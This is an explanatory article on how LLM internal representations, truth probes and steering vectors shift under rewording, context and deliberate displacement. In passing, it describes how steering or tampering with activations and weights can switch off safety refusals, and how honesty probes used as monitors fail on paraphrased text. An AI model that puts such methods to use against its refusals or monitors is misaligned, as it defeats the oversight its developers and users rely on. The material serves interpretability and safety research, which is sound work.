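# Brittleness and targeted manipulation of internal representations in large language models

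## What internal representations are and what makes them brittle

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. To make a prediction, the model computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text at each stage of the calculation. These lists are its internal representations, or activations. Everything the model does with a text depends on them, because later stages receive the results of earlier stages only through these lists.

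Researchers try to read a model's activations, for example to check whether it is producing a statement that its activations represent as false, and to edit them to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Both uses assume that activations stay the same when nothing important has changed. A representation is brittle when a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, alters what the activations encode or how the model then behaves. In targeted manipulation, someone chooses the change to produce a particular effect. Much of the interest in these problems comes from safety training, the stage after a model's main training in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal also depends on activations, so shifting them can in principle switch it off.

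### One sentence inside a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. To see what one does, take the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; suppose there are eight here, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a starting vector for it, the embedding. From then on every token has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After L layers the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum,

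x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the embedding and each o is what one layer added. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. In small models the vector has hundreds of dimensions, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands.

A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately. Information about "Chicago" can therefore reach the full stop's vector only through attention. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

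Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, traced where LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta, represents the fact that the sentence is false. They put two labelled examples before the sentence and ended the prompt with "This statement is:". They first ran the model on a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every activation. Then they ran the Chicago version repeatedly, each time replacing the activation at one position and layer with the saved one, and recorded how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

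Swaps made a difference at three places in the prompt: the name of the city, where the activation presumably just encodes which city it is; the last word of the statement and its full stop; and the end of the prompt, where the model is already forming its answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model gathers information about the whole statement at the second of these, and for most of their later work on this model they used the residual stream at the full stop in layer 15.

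### Directions, probes and steering

An activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and nobody can read it by eye. The usual approach is to look for a direction, a unit vector along which some property such as truth appears to vary. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of true statements and on a set of false ones, record the activation at the same layer and position each time, average each set, and subtract:

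θ = μ_true − μ_false

Whatever the two sets share, such as their sentence pattern, cancels out. Dividing θ by its length gives the direction.

Any other average difference between the sets also remains in the direction. In simple statements about cities, true sentences also tend to be more familiar. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to it. When "not" was inserted, the correlation became −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", although that makes the statement false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, at one of the layers they examined, the axis separating true from false plain statements was roughly at right angles to the axis for negated statements. A direction computed from plain statements alone may therefore partly reflect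 how familiar a pairing of words is.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights can be the difference-in-means vector or come from a standard fitting method such as logistic regression, and the two methods can give different weights. For example, if an unrelated feature lies at an oblique angle to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the weights away from that feature. Marks and Tegmark found that both kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying statements, but that the difference in means gave directions with more influence on the model's output.

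Steering goes the other way and writes to the activations. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, set it out, the operator replaces the activation x at a chosen layer with

x + αv

where v is a unit vector and α sets the strength. It is tempting to treat a probe's weights and a steering vector as one and the same thing, since a computer stores both as a list of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show why they differ. Suppose we describe the activations in new units, so that every first coordinate doubles. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect as before, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same reading. The two pointed the same way in the old units and no longer do in the new ones. A vector that reads a property well can therefore be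 a poor one for changing it.

The practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which need two dimensions. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when adding days or months.

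The weak version, by contrast, cannot be refuted by any counterexample. As Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". They would prefer to state the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. An older experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello shows how much the result depends on the choice of feature. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while those trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 per cent.

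Lee and colleagues also insist that showing a probe can decode a feature does not show that the model uses the feature to produce its output. This distinction matters for brittleness. A probe may succeed on information that the later layers ignore.

### Three kinds of brittleness

Encoded information can fade when the wording changes. A probe that separates true from false statements well on sentences like its training sentences does worse when the same statements are rephrased or reformatted. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports this across several probing methods, model families and datasets. The drop alone doesn't show whether the information is gone or has moved to a direction the probe doesn't measure. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for bare statements mostly pointed in quite different directions from probes for the same task with an instruction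 to judge correctness, so at least in that case, some of the failure seems to come from the information moving.

A direction can also change meaning, so that a probe still separates two groups cleanly, but not the groups its label describes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that ranked factual answers above non-factual ones at the start of a conversation and below them later. The order reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. This is worse for monitoring than fading, because a flipped probe keeps giving confident readings, whereas a drop to chance at least shows that something is wrong.

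A model's behaviour can also change when someone displaces its activations directly, even if the prompt stays the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that adding even random vectors led several models to answer some harmful requests that they otherwise refused. But the vectors were between a quarter of and twice the length of an average activation, so the displacements were substantial, and it is debatable whether a model should withstand them.

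Some change in representations is necessary. The token "Chicago" starts from the same embedding in a sentence about the Broadway musical *Chicago* as in one about the city. Only the layers can distinguish the two meanings, by changing the vector according to the words around it. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer without layers predicts each next token from the current one alone, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but cannot use any earlier words.

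Context also changes how models represent truth, often for the better. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, gave four models statements with and without an accompanying passage and compared the vectors that separated true from false completions. In the early layers, the vector with the passage was nearly perpendicular to the vector without it. The two moved closer in the middle layers but never coincided. The passage usually pushed true and false further apart. By the final layer, it did so for the Llama model on seven of eight datasets, while results for the other three models were more mixed. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

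Calling a representation brittle requires a judgement about which changes to the input should not affect it. Paraphrasing a statement should not change whether the model represents it as true, but relevant evidence may well do so. A long role-play is an intermediate case on which researchers can reasonably disagree.

### Who can displace a representation

How far someone can shift an activation depends on what they have access to. Someone who can only write the prompt, which includes every ordinary user, can reach only the activations that some sequence of tokens produces.

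Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also pause the calculation at any layer and add any vector to the activations, including vectors that no text would produce. Someone who can change the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, can alter how it turns text into activations for every later prompt. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

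*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) defines tampering as changing a model's activations or weights, as distinct from attacking it through its input. Tampering is an obvious concern for models whose weights are public. It also matters for a closed model if someone steals or leaks its weights, or if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change the weights without seeing them. In the same paper, the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out input attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering to make results comparable, and they note that unsafe modifications can be accidental as well as deliberate.

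### A worked example: chosen and random displacements

Access matters so much because a chosen displacement can change a model's output far more than a random one of the same size. As a two-dimensional example, suppose a linear readout has the weight vector w = (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the model behaves safely whenever the weighted sum exceeds 24. An activation x = (6, 2) gives 18 + 8 = 26, which is safe with a margin of 2.

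Now allow a perturbation, a displacement of the activation, with a budget of 0.5, meaning that its length may not exceed 0.5. That is about 8 per cent of the length of x. A displacement δ changes the sum by

w · δ = 5 × 0.5 × cos φ = 2.5 cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and δ. The worst choice points straight against w and is δ = (−0.3, −0.4). It moves the activation to (5.7, 1.6), where the sum is 17.1 + 6.4 = 23.5. The margin has fallen by 2.5 and the decision flips. A displacement of the same length at right angles to w, such as (0.4, −0.3), changes nothing whatever. If the angle is random, about one displacement in five flips the decision.

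If the space has 4,096 dimensions but w still has length 5 and the margin is still 2, the worst displacement still lowers the margin by 2.5, because the formula contains only lengths and an angle. A random displacement of the same length is now nearly harmless. The squared components of a random unit vector add up to 1, so with 4,096 components each square averages 1/4,096, and the component along w is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The typical shift is therefore 2.5/64, or roughly 0.04, which is a fiftieth of the margin. An aimed displacement of length 0.4 is enough to reach the threshold, whereas one in a random direction would typically need a length of about 64 × 0.4, or 25.6.

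Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general rule for linear classifiers: in d dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case displacement to have the same effect. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), gives a conservative lower bound of 15 for this factor in one case with 2,500 dimensions. The 2016 paper also covers an adversary who can choose any displacement within a random subspace of m dimensions. This adversary needs a displacement about √(d/m) times the worst-case one. If m is a hundredth of d, the factor is 10, which in the example means a displacement of 4, compared with 25.6 for random noise. A model that withstands random noise may therefore still fail under a much smaller displacement in a chosen direction.

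Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide. Fawzi and colleagues can extend their rule to curved decision boundaries only where the curvature is small, and for random noise the curvature their proof allows shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. There is direct evidence of less smooth behaviour in language models. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation around the circle of weekdays in equal steps, in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The output hardly changed near each day but changed fast between days, so the circle behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous range. In such cases, the effect of a small displacement poorly predicts the effect of a larger one, because the output may barely change until the activation crosses a boundary, and then change abruptly.

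## How small changes in wording affect what representations encode

A typo can shift a model's activations, but a model that has learned that Paris is in France should still represent the claim as true when someone misspells a word or puts the words in an odd order. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Patrick Haller and colleagues at Meta and the University of Zurich tested whether ten openly available models do this. Researchers already knew that trivial changes to the format of questions alter scores on standard benchmarks. Haller and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens because models fail to use knowledge they have or because the knowledge itself depends on the wording.

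### The experiment

They took statements with known truth values and scored each one in three ways. The first was a linear probe on the residual stream at the statement's last token. The second was a non-linear probe, a small neural network that reads the same activation and can detect patterns that no single direction captures, for instance if true statements formed a cluster with false ones all around it. The third method used the model's output. They showed the model six worked examples, asked whether the statement was correct or incorrect, and compared the probabilities p_c and p_i that the model assigned to the two answers:

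P(True) = p_c / (p_c + p_i)

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods reached at least 0.96 on the True-False dataset, which contains simple sentences about topics such as cities and animals.

The researchers then altered the statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They inserted, deleted or replaced up to five characters, added stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("In France, the city of Paris is"), and used a model to translate the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements and reversed the labels to match.

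To put these changes on one scale, they needed a measure of how far a text lies from what the model saw in training. They used perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Familiar text should score low. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published their training corpus, by counting how often each sequence of six tokens occurs in it. Across twelve versions of the True-False dataset, the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity. That is a fair match, though it leaves about half the variation unexplained (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Translation exposes a weakness in the measure. It replaced nearly every word and lowered the AUC sharply,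 yet perplexity hardly rose.

For each model and dataset, they plotted the AUC against the average perplexity of each altered version and fitted a straight line. A flat line means the model separates true from false statements equally well however unfamiliar the wording is. The more steeply the line slopes downward, the more that separation depends on familiar wording.

### Reading the slopes

Besides True-False, they used three question sets, pairing each question with one of its candidate answers: TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are the slopes that *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* lists for two sizes of Llama 3.1:

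| Model and method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| 8B, non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| 70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| 70B, non-linear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| 70B, P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

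The main text swaps the linear and non-linear values for True-False, which matters little. A larger discrepancy is that it gives two non-linear slopes for the 8B model on MMLU, −1.76 and −0.53. The first probably comes from a subset of eleven subjects and the second from the whole exam. The subset includes three high-school history subjects, which have three of the four steepest slopes among all 57 subjects.

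The paper calls these slopes "standardized", and that is puzzling. Normally, standardizing means multiplying the raw slope b by the standard deviation of the predictor and dividing by that of the outcome. With a single predictor, b is the covariance divided by s_x², so

β = b · s_x / s_y = cov(x, y) / (s_x s_y) = r

A slope scaled by the standard deviations of the points it was fitted to equals the correlation, which cannot fall below −1. A value of −5.30 is possible only if the standard deviations come from somewhere else, such as a pool of all the models and datasets. For example, if the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.70 while perplexity rises from 10 to 30, the raw slope is −0.01. If the pooled standard deviations are 60 for perplexity and 0.15 for AUC, the scaled slope is −0.01 × 60 / 0.15 = −4. Haller and colleagues do not state how they scaled the slopes, so the signs are easier to trust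 than the sizes.

On True-False, the non-linear slope is about the same for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (−0.45 and −0.43) and much steeper at 70 billion (−1.53). Part of this difference may come from the perplexity scale, because the slope measures AUC lost per unit of perplexity and larger models usually assign lower perplexities. If two models lose the same AUC but one model's perplexity rises only a quarter as much, its slope is four times as steep. The slopes for P(True) go the other way on the same dataset, from −0.71 at 3 billion parameters to −0.37 at 70 billion.

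The check against OLMo's corpus has a similar problem. When Haller and colleagues replaced perplexity with corpus counts, the AUC again fell as the text became rarer, with slopes of 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True) (positive because a higher count means more familiar text). They call the effect more pronounced than with perplexity, but they compare it with Llama's perplexity slopes. OLMo's own perplexity slopes are −1.37 and −0.54, so the effect is weaker when measured by counts, though still present.

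Google's Gemma 3 models fit the general conclusion poorly. For the version with 4 billion parameters, the non-linear slope was within one standard error of zero on all four datasets. A flat slope can mean either that the representation is robust or that the probe never worked. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their size comparison for this reason, since its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59. The linear slopes for Gemma are nearly all exactly 0.00 with an error of 0.00, which looks more like a failed probe than a robust representation.

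The same issue complicates their comparison of subjects. They found that subjects with more familiar text were not more robust and suggest that adding training data alone may not help. Electrical engineering has a high perplexity (19.3) and a gentle slope (−0.20), but its AUC starts at 0.64 and has little room to fall. Sociology and high-school European history start at similar AUCs (0.80 and 0.83) and still have very different slopes (−0.57 and −2.03). However, the average history question is about eleven times as long as the average sociology question, so length may matter more than subject.

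Haller and colleagues tested whether the decline occurs only because the model cannot answer some questions. They selected the MMLU questions that the 8B model answered correctly in the ordinary exam. AUC was higher on these questions but fell at least as fast. The slope for the non-linear probe was −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions, and the slope for P(True) was −0.67, against −0.59. Missing knowledge therefore does not fully explain the decline. However, the selection used only the original wording, and a model might still pick the right option after the typos even where the probe fails.

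### A brittle probe or a brittle representation

In most earlier tests, researchers trained a probe on one set of sentences and applied it, unchanged, to another. If the probe fails on the second set, the problem may be entirely in the probe. Suppose the model represents true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) in two dimensions, and rewording moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) now gives every statement a score of zero. The model still separates the two groups perfectly, and a new probe trained on the reworded statements would learn the weights (0, 1). If the rewording instead moved every statement to (0, 0), no probe could distinguish true statements from false ones.

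Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A change of direction alone cannot explain a drop in performance here, because the new probe would learn the new direction. The two tests gave different results for negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. With new probes, negation did not lower the AUC at all, so the earlier failure was due to the old probes.

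In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country. It reached an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The representations of the five-city statements therefore did contain information about their truth, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

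A previously trained probe can fail badly on paraphrased text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty was tested in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions worded like its training data, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, which is close to chance. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a monitor. But the test used a previously trained direction, so it cannot show that paraphrasing erased the distinction. Haller and colleagues could have shown that, but they did not test ordinary paraphrases because they found it hard to generate ones that were both faithful and unusual enough. Their evidence concerns damaged, rearranged and translated text.

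### Whether the information survives elsewhere

Even a new probe reads only the layer where researchers place it. Haller and colleagues tried six layers of each model (four for the smallest), chose the one that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones too. That may put altered text at a disadvantage, since the model may need more layers to process it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) cites earlier work that traced the repair of typos to particular layers. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic.

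The 70B model has 80 layers, but the only ones tested were 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last, which leaves a large gap after layer 28. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that layer 33 of this model best separated true from false statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also chose layer 33 for the closely related Llama 3.3 70B. The steep decline in the largest model may therefore be due more to the choice of layers than to the model itself. The gentler slopes for P(True) support this explanation, because the model would be unlikely to judge altered statements so well if it had lost the information in every layer. This evidence is not conclusive, since the P(True) prompt also includes examples and an instruction to judge.

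What a probe can detect also depends on which token it reads. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B could read how often a letter occurs in a word with over 90 per cent accuracy from the word's own tokens. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy stayed below 80 per cent, so a probe there alone would have underestimated what the model had encoded. A typo in the middle of a statement could plausibly interfere with the same transfer of information from one token to another, although this experiment tested letter counts rather than facts about cities.

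The missing information is less likely to be stored in a non-linear form, at least at the positions tested, because the non-linear probe's performance declined about as fast as the linear one's in the 8B model and faster in the 70B model. Still, a small network like this probe cannot detect everything. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared several decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. Only a non-linear probe could recover the answer in five of them, and no decoder could in another five, even though steering still worked.

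The experiment gives good evidence that, in the Llama and OLMo models, unusual text makes truth harder to read at the last token in the layers tested. Haller and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the models' knowledge is itself shallow, but supporting it would require probes at every layer and at several token positions.

### Evidence for a stable truth direction

Bao and colleagues take a more favourable view of the truth direction. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them, unchanged, on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Simple probes did about as well as complex ones in the stronger models, which suggests the differences come from the models. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on question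 answering.

These results conflict less with the typo experiment than they seem to. Negation is ordinary English and common in training data, and it did no harm in the typo experiment either. A larger model could handle grammatical variation better and still do poorly on text full of stray commas. Bao and colleagues also used a lenient standard, counting any AUC above 0.5 (chance level) as success.

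Poulis and colleagues add that such success depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, ranking nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, and directions from later layers were more similar to each other. The early probes seem to have picked up a mixture of truth and the presence of "not".

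Two controls make it unlikely that probes succeed without detecting anything about truth. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, probes trained on it had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used classifiers that saw only a statement's wording. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations between Spanish and English, these classifiers scored 0.50, whereas the activation probes of Marks and Tegmark had scored 0.96 and 0.99. The comparison came out differently for two other pairs of datasets.

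Ying and colleagues argue that both camps have concluded too much from whether old probes transfer. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or facts within fiction, worked well on the other four. But they did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data together worked in every case, so there is a direction that works in all these cases, even though probes trained on one kind of data miss it.

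That does not prove the model has a single notion of truth. If truth varies along the first axis for one topic and along the second for another, the weights (1, 1) can separate true from false statements on both topics just by adding two unrelated features. The steering results give this doubt some support, because steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

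Ying and colleagues also show that the angle between two probes can be misleading. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and differences in the latter have little effect on classification. They therefore weight the comparison of two probes a and b by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. So the truth directions that Poulis and colleagues found with and without an instruction may be more alike in practice than the near-right angle between them suggests. But adding the instruction also made their old probes perform much worse in some layers, and that result does not depend on angles.

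These probes may detect something narrower than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. False answers that arise from learned but misleading associations produce activations much like those of correct answers, while false answers with no basis in the model's knowledge produce distinct ones. This would fit the typo results well, since a misspelt name should make recall harder without changing what is true.

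Some evidence also suggests that stability inside a model matters for its behaviour. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations to estimate how well a model's confidence in a statement holds up when combined with other claims. The median score across models was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines, where higher scores mean greater stability. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable statements shifted more than more stable ones held with equal confidence when a user repeatedly challenged them.

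## How examples in the prompt reorganise representations

Unlike typos, examples in a prompt are meant to change what a model represents. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model usually translates the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples can only work through its activations, and several groups have measured how those activations change.

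### Similarity between prompts

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, studied two openly available models, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters and Vicuna with 13 billion. They gave the models points on a straight line and asked them to complete another. One prompt listed (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), then ended with the x-coordinate 0.49. These points lie on y = 20x + 5, so the answer is 14.8. Two points determine a line, but some prompts contained as many as eight, and the researchers counted those beyond the first two as extra examples. They used 256 prompts about 16 lines, with eight different slopes.

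They expected prompts about lines with the same slope to become more alike inside the model, and tested this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity instead of individual activations. They wrote their expectation as a hypothesis matrix H, with a row and a column for every prompt, a 1 where two prompts shared a slope and a 0 elsewhere. Then they ran each prompt and merged the activations of all its tokens at one layer into one vector by keeping the largest value in each dimension. They standardised these vectors so that a few dimensions with unusually large values would not dominate, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair to get a second matrix, M. The correlation between the entries of H and M measures how well the model's activations fit the hypothesis.

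Suppose only the first two of three prompts share a slope, so the three pairs have the entries 1, 0 and 0 in H. If their measured similarities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation is 0, because the two prompts that share a slope are no more similar than the average pair. If extra points change the similarities to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.98.

In both models, as the prompts included more points, this correlation rose in every layer tested except the first, and the errors in the answers fell. A probe trained to read the slope from the merged vectors also became more accurate, and the models made smaller errors where the probe did better.

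These links to behaviour are correlations. Both measures improve with the number of points, so they would rise together even if the model never used the measured similarity. The similarity itself may also increase because prompts about the same line contain similar numbers, and longer lists of such numbers may resemble each other more. The lack of improvement in the first layer counts against this explanation, since activations there should be closest to the raw text.

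In a second task, the models read a few short sentences and answered a question. For example, a prompt might say that Patricia is reading a book, Joseph is swimming, and Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia and is a neighbour of Joseph, then ask what Oliver is doing. The remark about the neighbour is a distraction. Adding one solved example to the prompt made both models much more accurate. It also made their representations of prompts more alike when the prompts asked about the same person or had the same answer, although in Llama-2 this increase in similarity was statistically significant in only one of the five layers tested.

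Yousefi and colleagues also measured attention in this task. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much is copied from it. The researchers divided the average weight the answer gave to the informative sentence, here the one about Patricia, by the average weight it gave to the whole prompt. A ratio of 2 means that tokens in that sentence get, on average, twice as much weight as tokens in the whole prompt. The solved example raised this ratio, most strongly in the middle layers, and higher ratios went with more correct answers, though this is again a correlation. If the "whole prompt" includes the solved example, the ratio could also rise simply because the extra text gets little attention and lowers the average.

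### Words on a hidden grid

In the line task, a model can use what it learned about numbers in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether context could replace the relations a model had already learned between words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they took a random walk over the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. Llama 3.1 8B was given only the resulting list of words, from which it had to infer which words were neighbours. Its task was to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

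At each point in the walk, the researchers took the latest 50 words and, for each distinct word, averaged the activations of its occurrences at one layer. They plotted the resulting vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most (the first principal component), then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. As the walk grew longer, a plot of the first two components at layer 26 of 32 came to look like the hidden grid, with neighbouring words next to each other.

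Representations in earlier layers stayed closer to the words' ordinary meanings. In one version of the task, the words were arranged on a ring and the model saw random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on almost opposite sides of the ring in layer 26, where the context had placed them.

To measure this change without relying on a picture, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Here the nodes are words, each edge joins two neighbours, and h is a word's average activation vector:

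E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over the edges (i, j)

The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. Take a ring A-B-C-D with its words on the corners of a unit square. If the corners follow the order of the ring, each of the four edges has length 1 and the energy is 4. If B and C swap places, the edges A-B and C-D become diagonals with a squared length of 2, while B-C and D-A still have length 1. The energy is then 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. (The formula in the paper counts each edge in both directions, which doubles these values to 8 and 12.)

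A low energy does not by itself show that the vectors match the graph. Halving the square's sides cuts the energy from 4 to 1 without changing the arrangement, and giving every word the same vector cuts it to zero. Dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words corrects for scale. For the unit square that sum is 8, so the correct order scores 0.5 and the swapped order 0.75, and resizing the square does not change these scores. Park and colleagues also repeated their analysis on standardised vectors and got similar though noisier results.

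In Llama, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Accuracy here means the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours. The paper concludes that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

They also proved a link between energy and the plots. If a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy while varying by fixed minimum amounts in several directions, its first two principal components are the graph's spectral embedding, a standard set of coordinates for drawing a graph. The measured components had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with these coordinates for the grid and about 0.75 for a honeycomb.

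### When the old meaning is strong

Park and colleagues also tested the days of the week, which the model already represents as a circle. They shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The energy fell only in the third and fourth components. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first, but switched to the new order with enough examples.

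The model kept the old structure and added the new one, which came to guide its answers even though it accounted for less of the variation in activations. Monitoring only the directions along which activations vary most can therefore miss the structure that guides the answers. In this experiment, it would have shown the ordinary structure of the week while the model answered according to the new structure.

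Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They changed the first two principal components of the current word's activation to match the average for another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. It was in 61 per cent of cases on the ring and 57 per cent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 per cent without any change. Changing three components raised the figures to 77 and 68 per cent. Random changes had no such effect. The components therefore influence the output, but the researchers call the causal relationship incomplete.

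### Copying as a simpler explanation

A model could also continue the walk without any map, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating whatever came next. Park and colleagues considered this possibility. If there are n words and each entry in the list is a random choice among them, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a list of length l is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

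For 25 words, this chance is already 64 per cent after 25 entries. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, so copying was rejected as the explanation. But the formula assumes perfect copying once a word has appeared. A mechanism that needs several repetitions to copy reliably would not fit the formula's curve either.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying does explain the results. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information in parallel. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction circuits, which combine two kinds of head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to the current token's activation. Induction heads then use this information to find the token that followed the current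 one earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

Arditi switched off different heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them, and recorded the approximate accuracy on the grid:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
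|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
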